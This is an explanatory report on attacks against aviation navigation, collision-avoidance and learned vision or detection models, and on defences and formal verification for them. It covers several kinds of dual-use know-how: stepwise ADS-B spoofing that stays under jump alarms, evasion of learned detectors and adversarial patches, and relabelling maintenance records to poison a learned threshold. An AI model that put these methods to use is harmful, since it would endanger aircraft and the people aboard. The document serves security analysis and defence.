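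Interference continued in 2026. LETA's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported hundreds of GPS disruptions in Latvian airspace in June. Public maps such as GPSJAM infer interference from aircraft broadcasts, as Barodzka (2026) explains in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*. They can therefore show where aircraft had trouble, but not directly where the transmitter was, and a region with no traffic will look clear. Manufacturers can collect better evidence on board. Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, describe a monitor that logs symptoms of interference and where the aircraft was at the time.

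*Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes a 2022 spoofing attack around Dallas that confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots had to use ground-based navigation and radar guidance instead. GAO also cites jamming at Denver in 2022 and a truck driver who accidentally interfered with a GPS system at Newark in 2012. The Newark case shows that a false or missing signal does not prove that anyone intended harm.

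GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity*, an audit published on 21 September 2026, found that the FAA had identified the threats from spoofing and jamming but had not completed the assessments of risks and countermeasures needed to address them. The FAA also had no defined way to detect every kind of radio-spectrum threat in real time. Suitable monitoring tools exist, but FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason the agency lacked them. The FAA can therefore investigate an incident only after someone reports it. Until then, a model that uses the affected signals may keep producing wrong outputs.

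The audit also covered the applications that pilots, the FAA and airlines use to exchange text. GAO found them vulnerable to interception and spoofing because of their protocol design and weak authentication and encryption. An attacker could, for example, send a fraudulent message cancelling a clearance, which might delay a flight or make it unsafe. GAO made nine recommendations, including a plan to strengthen authentication on these applications. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine on the FAA's behalf, but in early November GAO still described the monitoring tools as missing.

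### False aircraft on the collision-avoidance display

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is most airliners' last defence against a mid-air collision. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply after a fixed delay of 128 microseconds. To calculate the distance to an aircraft, TCAS subtracts that delay from the total waiting time, multiplies the rest by the speed of light and halves the result. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first warns the pilots with a traffic advisory. It may then issue a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or level off. Pilots must follow this instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's.

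Reply timing once protected TCAS against forgery. A transmitter that replies late appears farther away than it is, and earlier researchers' equipment replied much too late to look like a threat. In *On a Collision Course* (2024), Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues overcame this delay with fast software and commercially available equipment costing about $10,000. They tested the attack on certified avionics, with the antennas in a shielded enclosure so that no signals escaped.

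The attack system could reply up to 28 microseconds early. Light travels about 8.4 kilometres in that time, or 4.2 kilometres each way, so an attacker within 4.2 kilometres could make a false aircraft appear right next to the real one. In 200 laboratory trials with a false aircraft placed very close, a resolution advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear.

Longo and colleagues estimate the chance of triggering a resolution advisory at about 80 per cent, because an airliner at cruising speed covers 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds. They combined laboratory timings with a typical speed, and nobody tested the estimate in flight. Airliners usually cruise at an altitude of about ten kilometres, well out of range of this equipment on the ground. Aircraft within range would be climbing or descending near an airport, and would stay in range longer because they fly more slowly. TCAS issues no resolution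 advisories below about 1,000 feet, so false ones would not affect the last part of an approach.

The attack had other practical limits. No other aircraft shared the frequency in the laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's signals in busy airspace. The attacker would also need a powerful transmitter and precise knowledge of the target's position and movement. The false aircraft always appeared in the direction of the transmitter, although TCAS II does not use direction to determine when to issue instructions to climb or descend.

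The same team found that a forged command from a supposed ground station could switch off resolution advisories, leaving the crew with only warnings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) covered both this weakness and the one involving false aircraft in its January 2025 advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. An airline can remove the switch-off weakness by installing a newer transponder or ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. CISA listed no remedy for false aircraft. It considered both weaknesses unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory and knew of no attacks using them.

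ACAS X does not solve the false-aircraft problem by itself. Longo and colleagues cite a simulation in which attacks on it succeeded in 44 to 79 per cent of cases and moved the aircraft by 590 feet on average. They suggest that aircraft should check the vertical angle of each incoming reply. If a reply gives an altitude above the receiving aircraft but arrives from below, it is probably false. Airlines could add this check one aircraft at a time, whereas a new message format would need worldwide agreement.

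Events in Washington soon cast doubt on CISA's assessment. On 1 March 2025, aircraft approaching Reagan National Airport received collision alerts for more than three hours, but the pilots could see no other aircraft. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto et al., 2026) reconstructs the events from public radio recordings and aircraft broadcasts. The supposed intruder was at the same altitude in 106 of 110 messages, and controllers had no radar trace of it. Eight aircraft of different ages and from two manufacturers behaved alike, which makes an equipment fault very unlikely. The team concluded that a ground transmitter was the best explanation and reproduced a similar effect on a test bench.

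They also describe the incident as compelling evidence of an attack, which goes too far if "attack" implies hostile intent. They report that, according to a House committee letter, the FAA had traced the interference to Secret Service counter-drone equipment. If so, the source was a US government agency protecting restricted airspace. The incident still shows that false collision alerts can reach airliners in flight, and that this can happen without hostile intent.

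TCAS uses hand-written logic, so these cases do not involve tricking a learned model. But a learned replacement that used the same transponder replies would receive the same false information. Aviation professionals may also underestimate the problem. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) compared participants' opinions of radio links with the links' technical security. The gap between opinion and technical security was widest for TCAS and the transponder signals it relies on.

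### How a gradual attack avoids an alarm

Software can fairly easily flag a false aircraft that appears suddenly, or a real one that seems to jump. In a gradual attack, the attacker slightly changes a real aircraft's reported altitude, speed or heading in each message, so every new value is close to the last.

Ngamboé and colleagues simulated an attack that adds 82 feet to the altitude in the first record, 164 feet in the second, 246 feet in the third, and so on. Their records are 10 seconds apart, so the false climb is 492 feet per minute, which is gentle for an airliner. Suppose the aircraft is really flying level and the control centre has two alarms, with thresholds invented for this example. A jump alarm sounds if the altitude changes by more than 300 feet between consecutive records. A total-error alarm sounds if the reported altitude differs by more than 300 feet from an independent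 measurement.

| Altered records | Time since the attack began | Total error | Jump alarm | Total-error alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 82 feet | Silent | Silent |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 328 feet | Silent | Sounds |
| 13 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 1,066 feet | Silent | Sounds |
| 50 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 4,100 feet | Silent | Sounds |

If the attacker adds d feet per record, the total error after n records is n × d. The jump alarm compares only d with its threshold, so if d is below the threshold, it stays silent however long the attack lasts. After 13 records the error is more than 1,000 feet, a standard vertical separation between airliners. A conflict detector that relied on the false altitude could treat two aircraft at the same height as safely separated.

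The total-error alarm compares n × d with its threshold. An attacker who halves the step to 41 feet delays the alarm from the fourth record to the eighth but doesn't prevent it. The attacker could avoid the alarm by stopping at a total error of 290 feet, so the threshold limits the damage even when the alarm never goes off. The operator can't set the threshold very low, because ordinary measurement errors would keep triggering the alarm. The alarm is also useless if the "independent" measurement comes from the same forged signal.

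People may notice the drift too. If an aircraft cleared to stay level seems to be climbing slowly, a controller may call the pilot, who can read the true altitude from the instruments. During a real climb or descent, the controller expects the altitude to change and has less reason to ask.

### Learned detectors for false ADS-B messages

Simple alarms check one or two values at a time, while a learned detector can check many records together and find combinations that are unusual for a real flight. Ngamboé and colleagues built two learned detectors for ground-based air traffic control. One uses a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, and the other uses an extended long short-term memory network (xLSTM), which processes records in order and updates an internal memory with each one.

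They used recorded flights from the OpenSky Network, a volunteer network of receivers, and trained each detector in stages.

1. The network learned to predict the next record in genuine flights, so that it picked up how aircraft normally move.
2. The researchers added simulated attacks to a second set of flights and trained four specialised copies of the network, one each for false altitude, false speed, false heading and genuine traffic.
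3. They ran flights from a third set through all four copies and took the answer with the highest probability.

The speed attack added 1.9 knots per record, and the heading attack added one degree. The researchers also tested an attack that was new to the detectors, in which the aircraft's reported speed drops to zero and its reported position freezes for a short time. The table's main score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A perfect score is 100 per cent.

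| Measure | xLSTM, known attacks | Transformer, known attacks | xLSTM, unseen attack | Transformer, unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 98.9% | 94.3% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| False-positive rate | 1.2% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| False-negative rate | 1.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Processing delay | 7.26 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 7.49 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

On false speed, the specialised networks scored 98.9 and 98.7 per cent, compared with 88.6 to 94 per cent on a similar attack for the earlier detectors that Ngamboé and colleagues cite. The lower scores on the unseen attack are a concern because a one-line speed check would catch it, since an airliner can't stop in mid-air.

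Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem in daily use. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day. If a detector checked each flight once and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent, controllers would get about 530 false alarms a day. If attackers targeted one flight in 10,000, only four or five flights a day would be attacked, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Controllers would probably soon start to ignore the alarms. The test did not reflect how rare attacks would be, because it contained roughly equal numbers of examples of each attack and of genuine traffic.

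Ngamboé and colleagues also consider the xLSTM detector too slow for crowded airspace, although they note that its time of 7.26 seconds is within the 5 to 12 seconds a rotating radar takes to update its picture. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers about 0.9 nautical miles in 7.26 seconds. The researchers did not optimise the software for speed, so a working version might be faster.

The final detectors also use sequences of 50 records, which cover more than eight minutes of flight at 10-second intervals. In the worked example, the altitude was wrong by more than 1,000 feet after just over two minutes. Ngamboé and colleagues do not report how far a track had drifted when the detector first flagged it, so the high scores show that the detector can recognise a drifting track, but not whether it does so before the drift becomes dangerous.

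### Can an attacker evade the detector?

A learned detector processes the attacker's own messages, so an attacker can try to craft messages that evade it. Ngamboé and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector. Some prompt-injection defences failed once attackers adapted to them, and this detector could fail in the same way.

The simulated attacks were probably easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be. Each attack changed only one value. In the altitude attack, for example, the reported height rises while the reported rate of climb still indicates level flight. The network may have learned to detect this mismatch, and an attacker who kept the values consistent would remove it. Recorded flight data is also easy to obtain, so an attacker could train a similar detector and practise against it in private.

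In other ways, attacking an aviation model is harder than attacking a chatbot. A chatbot replies to every attempt, but a control centre does not tell the attacker whether its detector raised an alarm. Each attempt is also a radio transmission that investigators may be able to trace. For the Washington incident, Longo and colleagues used alert data from only two aircraft to narrow the likely source to about 4.3 square kilometres.

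In the study, the attacker also has full control of the radio channel and can suppress genuine messages. Ngamboé and colleagues chose this scenario because they considered it plausible and cheap to carry out. Sending false messages is cheap, but blocking the real ones at every ground receiver within range would be much harder. Any genuine messages that got through would make the aircraft appear in two places or jump back and forth, which even a simple alarm could detect.

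An invented aircraft is harder to detect because no genuine messages contradict it. If it follows a common route at a normal speed, its messages may be identical to those of a real flight, and a detector that examines only their content cannot tell the difference. Controllers could still expose it with multilateration, which calculates a transmitter's position from the times at which several receivers pick up its signal. An attacker can write any position into a message, but would find it much harder to make one transmitter's signal reach all of those receivers at times consistent with that position.

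## Can an attacker fool a learned camera or collision-avoidance system?

A forged radio message gives a model false information. An attacker can also exploit the model's own errors by slightly changing a real scene so that the model misreads it. Researchers have done this to camera-guided drones in flight. For larger aircraft, the evidence comes from still-image and simulator tests of landing, taxiing and collision-avoidance networks that airlines do not yet use.

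### The mathematics of evasion

An evasion attack is a search for a change d that satisfies two conditions:

f(x + d) is wrong, and ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is the original input, such as the brightness values that make up a picture, and f is the model, so f(x) is its normal output. The change d contains one adjustment for each value in x. The size of the change is ‖d‖, which researchers often measure as the largest adjustment to any single value. The bound e is the largest size the attacker allows, perhaps because a person would notice a bigger change.

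Testers can count a network that names objects as wrong whenever it gives a different name, but a network that estimates a position is always slightly off, so they have to set a tolerance. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, count an aircraft's estimated position as wrong if it is more than 1,000 metres from the true one.

An attacker who knows the model can find d efficiently by using gradients. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. For each value in the picture, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The usual search has four steps.

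1. Run the picture through the model and calculate the loss.
2. Calculate the gradient. Developers do nearly the same in training, but they adjust the model to lower the loss, while the attacker adjusts the picture to raise it.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any adjustment that exceeds e, and repeat until the output is wrong.

Tiny adjustments can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100,000 values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.002 in the direction that raises the score, the total change is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 2. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by about 0.006. This is why a network can work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail on a picture that an attacker has deliberately altered.

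An attacker who does not have the model cannot calculate its gradients. They must either query the model and use its outputs to guide the attack (an oracle attack), or develop the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target.

### What flight adds

An attacker standing near an airfield can only change what the camera sees, usually with a printed pattern called an adversarial patch, whereas the attacker in the formula edits pixels directly. The patch has to work after printing, from a moving aircraft and through an unfamiliar camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) gives several reasons why this is harder from the air than at street level, including longer distances, severe changes of scale, and changing viewpoints, light and weather.

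Attackers prepare for these conditions with a method called expectation over transformation. They optimise one pattern to raise the model's average loss over many simulated pictures with random tilts, lighting and noise. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) cites success rates above 80 per cent for printed patches designed this way against small drones' vision systems. It also notes that evaluations still rely on clean datasets and lack standard tests that include physical attacks.

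Distance limits the method more than those percentages suggest. A one-metre umbrella can fill a useful part of a drone's picture from 12 metres away, but a pattern would have to be 250 metres wide to fill the same part from three kilometres. A pattern lying flat on the ground would also look squashed from an airliner, which descends at about three degrees. From that angle, 100 metres of painted ground looks only about five metres tall.

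The bound e is also a poor description of how images change in flight. If a camera turns by a few degrees, almost every pixel changes, although the scene is the same. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a bound wide enough to include the rotated image would also include a vast number of images that no camera could take. A detector may therefore pass a test against small pixel changes and still fail when the aircraft banks.

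### Tests on runway detectors

Theau and Ducoffe, of Airbus, tested how banking and changes in contrast affect a research landing aid. The aid's neural network finds the runway's four corners in an image, and a conventional program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The researchers searched for the worst combination of roll angle and contrast in each of 100 images, using a gradient attack, random sampling and a program called GeoRobust. GeoRobust divides the range of angles and contrasts into boxes and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst case.

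The gradient attack did no better than random sampling, and with roll and contrast combined it did worse. It kept stopping at settings that caused larger errors than similar settings did, but far smaller errors than the worst settings. With up to 10 degrees of roll and a moderate range of contrast, the median error it caused levelled off at about 500 metres, while the median error GeoRobust caused passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per picture. A manufacturer that had run only the gradient attack would have overestimated the detector's safety, much as developers overestimated prompt-injection defences tested only against fixed attacks.

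Within 2,600 metres of the runway, about 15 degrees of roll was enough to make the system fail on more than 90 per cent of pictures. Farther out, it took about 30 degrees, which airliners rarely exceed.

These results are weaker evidence about attackers than about bad weather, since an attacker on the ground can't make the aircraft bank. Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 metres when the network did not detect the runway, so some of the failures are missing answers, which software can report to the crew, rather than believable false ones. The system's median error on unaltered pictures was about 200 metres, far too much for a landing. Theau and Ducoffe tested each picture separately and left sequences of frames for future work.

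No one appears to have published an experiment in which an aircraft using a learned landing aid flew towards an adversarial object beside a real runway. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists resistance to attack as one of three significant challenges for accurate runway detectors.

### A wrong frame and a wrong path

Research on taxiing shows how long an error must last to move an aircraft dangerously far, because the steering rule is simple enough to work through by hand. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes Boeing's TaxiNet, in which a network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the right wing and a hand-written controller steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

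*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives equations for a similar system on a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second:

new p = p + v × Δt × sin θ

new θ = θ + (v / L) × Δt × tan φ

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The aircraft is p metres to one side of the centreline and points θ degrees away from it. Its speed is v, the distance between its front and rear wheels is L, its steering angle is φ, and the time between pictures is Δt. The first two equations describe how the aircraft moves, and the third is the controller's rule. The controller has to use the network's estimates of p and θ because it does not know the true values.

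Suppose L is 5 metres, the camera takes 20 pictures a second, and an attack makes the network misplace the aircraft by 3 metres.

| What the attack achieves | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|
| One wrong picture | The steering changes by about 2.2 degrees for a twentieth of a second. Later pictures correct it, and the aircraft strays by about 1.5 centimetres. |
| The same error in every picture | The aircraft passes Boeing's 1.5-metre limit after about 6 seconds and settles 3 metres from the centreline. |

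The attacker therefore needs to make the network err in the same direction on about 120 consecutive images. If the errors pointed left and right at random, they would largely cancel out. An attack that only makes the output as wrong as possible gives the attacker no control over the direction, and *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that it might even improve the network's performance.

Some researchers judge an attack by what the whole vehicle does. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests patches in a simulated street while the complete driving system controls the car. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022), a program altered simulated taxiing scenes to worsen the aircraft's performance, and learned to blur the centreline as fog would. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*,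 Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) used a flight simulator to search for failures of a complete landing system, including its controller.

A control loop does not correct every error, even without an attacker. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found starting positions from which a taxiing network steered a simulated aircraft off the runway, particularly near the runway's edge. An attacker who knew these positions would only need to push the aircraft to the nearest one.

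### Attacks on drones in flight

Small drones fly close to people and often rely on a single camera, so they are much easier targets than airliners. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a chosen person. The drone's software draws a box around the person in the camera image and tries to keep the box the same size, so the drone moves forward if the box shrinks. When the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, the software draws the box around only a small part of the pattern. The person then seems farther away, and the drone approaches.

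The team designed its patterns with full knowledge of several published tracking networks. They suggest an attacker could get similar knowledge by buying the same drone and reverse-engineering it. In their first physical tests, an experimenter carried the drone, instead of letting it fly, towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. For two of the networks, the team had made a pattern designed to keep working as the drone approached. On both, it brought the drone within half a metre of the umbrella from all seven starting distances. Simpler patterns never brought it that close.

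They then flew three commercial drones, without knowing how their software worked, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres in 6 flights, and within 6 metres in 3 of them; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Crashed in 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Crashed in 8 flights |

The team caught a drone with a net gun from 9 metres. However, only one of their umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern happened to look like a standing person. Patterns generally worked poorly against networks they were not made for. On the team's combined score for attack strength, the progressive design averaged 53.6 per cent against the network it was made for and 4.0 per cent against others. The simpler design scored 33.9 and 13.1 per cent, so an attacker has to give up some strength against a known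 network to get a better chance against an unknown one.

Checking for consistency over time did not reliably stop the attack. A defence called PercepGuard examines the last ten boxes and raises an alarm if they do not move like a pedestrian's. It caught the basic attack 60.7 per cent of the time, but only 2.8 per cent after Xie and colleagues made realistic movement part of the attacker's goal. They measured this on recorded video, not in flight.

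An attacker can also disturb the camera itself. *Banshee* (2026) describes using sound to shake the stabilised mount that holds a drone's camera, so that the tracking software follows the wrong target. The attack succeeded in 79.1 per cent of physical trials on average, including some with the drone hovering at about 5 metres, although background conditions made the sound harder to control. The pattern-resistant detectors that researchers propose would not stop this attack, because it adds no pattern to the scene.

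Defences for the network exist. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) reports a detector that lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on simulated drone tracking. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe filters that limit how much any small region of a picture can affect the result. But they found no standard benchmark for air-taxi vision that combines deliberate attacks with weather and motion, so buyers cannot easily compare such products.

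### The ACAS Xu networks and what researchers proved

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory in each possible encounter and stored the scores in a table. The aircraft looks up its situation and takes the advisory with the best score. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced horizontal table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

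Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs about the encounter, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers, so the whole set would fit in a few megabytes.

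A neural network that serves as a compressed copy of a collision-avoidance table contains errors. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) shows unsafe regions in a network's advisories that the original table did not have. An attacker cannot add up thousands of tiny changes, as with an image, because the network has only five inputs. The attacker could instead look for an encounter in which the network gives the wrong advisory, then create that encounter with a real or forged aircraft.

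Testing cannot rule out such an attack, because the inputs vary continuously and no test set covers them all. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about how a neural network responds to every input in a range.

1. An engineer states a property. For example, if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".
2. The program writes the network as equations. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum z and passes on max(0, z), a rule called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
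3. It adds the opposite of the property and searches for an input that satisfies everything at once.
4. If no such input exists, the program has proved the property for the whole range. If one does, the engineers have found an example of the failure.

Such a program can also check whether evasion is possible. The engineer picks an input x, and the program determines whether any change d within the bound e alters the advisory.

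The search is hard because each ReLU either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains how the original program avoided trying most of them. It temporarily allowed ReLU outputs that didn't match their inputs, corrected the mismatches as the search progressed, and split the problem into separate cases only when necessary. Researchers used the program to check ten desired properties of the prototype networks, which were about ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could handle.

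Those proofs cover only the networks' response to the numbers they receive, so they offer no protection against a spoofed position.

### How far proofs scale

Nine years later, proof still works best on small networks. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex requires grows exponentially with network size. They also cite a comparison of several proof methods for collision avoidance, in which no method could both settle every question and handle large networks.

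Camera systems are much larger. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that to prove anything about a taxiing network, earlier researchers had to shrink the pictures from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey. This reduced each picture from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also had to replace the camera with a small network that generated similar pictures, so the proof covers only those generated pictures, not everything a real camera might see.

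Newer methods extend proofs to realistic changes of view. Durand and colleagues, from the air-taxi maker Joby Aviation and the company Safe Intelligence, calculate limits on how much each pixel can change as a camera moves over a flat surface such as a runway, then pass those limits to a verification program. Their method ran up to 89 per cent faster than earlier work and gave limits up to 7 per cent tighter. It exposed weaknesses to camera motion in a network that judges whether a runway is visible. The method assumes a mostly flat scene with nothing blocking the view, which suits a runway better than a city rooftop. *Conv-Reluplex*, from November 2026, extends the original approach to convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition.

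Christensen and colleagues avoid the scaling problem with a "Safety Net". They compare a network with every entry in the collision-avoidance table and store the entries it gets wrong in a small second table, which the aircraft checks first. Their best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the data. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original horizontal table and more than 10 times smaller than the vertical one.

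The result is correct at every point in the table, but the check does not cover the continuous range between points. An earlier Safety Net did check whole regions, but only for a much narrower set of encounters. The new tests also used simplified systems, and the tables for the full standards are up to 10,000 times larger. No one could build a Safety Net for a runway camera, because no table lists the right answer for every possible picture.

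The US transport department's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) likewise calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models and more research on monitoring them in flight.

### Learned drone deconfliction under attack

Deconfliction means keeping aircraft out of each other's way. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) studied a simulated drone that learned by trial and reward to reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles. Its inputs were its position relative to the destination and to the nearest obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity from ADS-B.

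Their attacker knew the drone's policy, the network that turns these inputs into actions, and used 50 gradient steps to find the most harmful change within a bound. They suggest an attacker could approximate the policy by recording unencrypted ADS-B messages and training an imitation, but did not test that step.

To defend the drone, they trained several policies against a second network that tried to cause trouble. During training, the drone's action was a mixture:

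action = (1 − α) × the drone's choice + α × the adversary's choice

With α set from 0.1 to 0.4, the adversary controlled 10 to 40 per cent of each action. No single policy was best at every attack strength, so a selection program switched between policies. It favoured those whose predicted rewards shifted least under attack and gradually discounted old results.

Over 100 test flights with four moving obstacles, the switching method earned about 50 per cent more reward on average than existing robust methods. The gain in safety was much smaller, with about 5 per cent more conflict-free flights than ordinary adversarial training. The number of conflicts was steadier under ordinary adversarial training. Most of the switching method's benefit seems to have come from shorter routes.

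The attack was also unsubtle. Panda and Guo allowed changes of up to 2.5, which is larger than the 1.5-unit safety zone around the drone if both figures use the same units. A simple check for sudden jumps might catch such a change. In a separate test, they added a small, persistent error to the drone's position, and the switching method kept the drone closer to its intended path than the alternatives did. An attacker can do much worse when the size of the changes is unlimited. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) showed that false position data can make a simulated drone collide.

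### Are physical attacks practical?

Sceptics can argue that a pattern near a runway would have to be enormous, keep working as the aircraft approached at about 70 metres per second, and mislead a network the attacker does not know well in the same direction for many seconds. The crew would also have other instruments, and an attacker who wanted to disrupt an airport could do so more easily with a radio transmitter.

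An attacker needs to fool the system on only one landing approach, and can choose an evening with low sun or poor visibility. A fixed object could also affect every aircraft that lands. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious deviation on each approach, and 500 aircraft landed each day, the chance of at least one deviation would be about 5 per cent a day, assuming the approaches were independent.

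A failed attempt would set this attacker back more than it would somebody sending hostile emails, though, because pilots who abandon a landing report why, and a large, odd pattern near the runway is easy to find and remove. The reply is therefore most convincing if the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the network and nothing on board checks the camera independently. For airliners, practical difficulty makes the attack unlikely, but a manufacturer cannot rely on it as the only protection, because cameras and published attack methods will both change during an aircraft's decades in service. Xie and colleagues' flights have already shown that such attacks can work in practice against drones that follow people.

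Those flights are the closest thing to field evidence in these studies, but they were tests the researchers ran on drones they had bought. The team told the manufacturers before publishing. None of the studies documents a hostile attack on a learned model in service, but this is weak reassurance because so few aircraft carry one. An investigator would also need the stored images to tell an attack from an ordinary error, because an attack that makes a model misread a runway leaves no malware or forged message behind.

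## How could training data, suppliers or maintenance records be corrupted?

An attacker who cannot reach a model in use may still be able to poison it by corrupting the data or software that go into it. Poisoning can affect every aircraft that later carries the model, whereas a false radio message or a printed pattern affects only the aircraft that encounter it. It also requires a different kind of attacker, such as a clerk at a labelling firm who can relabel training pictures, rather than someone with a transmitter beside an airfield.

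### Who handles a model on its way to an aircraft

The entries below are inferences from how developers usually organise such work.

| Step | Who could interfere | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Contributors to public archives, airline staff, anyone with access to a sensor | Flight tracks, sensor readings, fault reports |
| Labelling | Staff of the labelling firm, or an intruder using their accounts | Runway outlines, fault categories |
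| Training | The developer's engineers, and the authors of software libraries and ready-made networks | The training set, the code, the starting parameters |
| Conversion to flight hardware | Engineers and toolmakers who shrink the network to fit the aircraft's computer | The final parameters |
| Loading | Staff who store, distribute and install the software | The file itself, or which version an aircraft receives |
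| Maintenance | Mechanics, repair firms, administrators of ground computers | Alarm settings, and the records that train the next version |

After training a network with high-precision numbers, developers round its parameters so that it runs on a small computer, a step that is easy to overlook. Rounding changes the outputs slightly, and a malicious trainer could in principle hide behaviour that appears only after rounding. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat its tests on the rounded model.

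A mechanic may load data onto an aircraft with a portable device or over a wireless link at the gate. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) lists wireless network units and the onboard maintenance system among possible targets. An aircraft's flight-control network is mostly separate from the airline's and passengers' networks, but some communication equipment serves more than one of them.

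The Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Operational Technology Cybersecurity Recommendations Report* warns that many ground systems used to build, test and maintain aircraft still run old operating systems with known weaknesses. It lists unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds among the possible effects of an attack. An attacker who can change a threshold directly doesn't need to poison the model that calculates it. But an engineer can find a direct change by comparing the setting with a backup, whereas a threshold that a model learned from altered records looks legitimate.

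### How three altered records move a threshold

Suppose an airline wants a warning before a pump fails. It has one old vibration reading from each of 20 pumps, in millimetres per second, all invented for this example. Ten of the pumps kept running without trouble, and ten failed within the next 100 flights.

- Healthy pumps: 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 4.0
- Failing pumps: 5.2, 5.8, 6.2, 6.6, 7.0, 7.0, 7.4, 7.8, 8.2, 8.8

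The training rule puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. An attacker with access to the maintenance database then changes the outcomes for the pumps that read 5.2, 5.8 and 6.2 from "failed" to "no fault found".

| | Original records | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of "healthy" pumps | 3.0 (10 pumps) | 3.63 (13 pumps) |
| Average of failing pumps | 7.0 (10 pumps) | 7.54 (7 pumps) |
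| Threshold | 5.0 | 5.59 |

If vibration in a worn pump rises by 0.1 every ten flights, the warning now comes about 59 flights late. The delay depends heavily on the training rule. A rule that puts the threshold midway between the highest healthy reading and the lowest failing one would move it from 4.6 to 6.4, delaying the warning by 180 flights. The pump that read 5.2 failed within 100 flights. At the same rate of increase, it would have taken 120 flights to reach the new threshold, so it would have failed before the warning.

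A check for impossible values would find nothing, because every reading is genuine and mechanics often remove parts that turn out to be sound. The airline's best chance of detecting the tampering is to compare its database with the repair shop's own reports on the same pumps, provided the attacker cannot edit both.

Relabelling healthy pumps as failed would instead lower the threshold. According to *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), early maintenance of an aircraft engine wastes labour and flying time, while delayed maintenance could in the worst case lead to engine failure and deaths. Scheduled inspections limit the risk from delayed maintenance as long as the airline keeps them, but the risk grows if the airline lengthens the intervals between inspections because it trusts the predictions.

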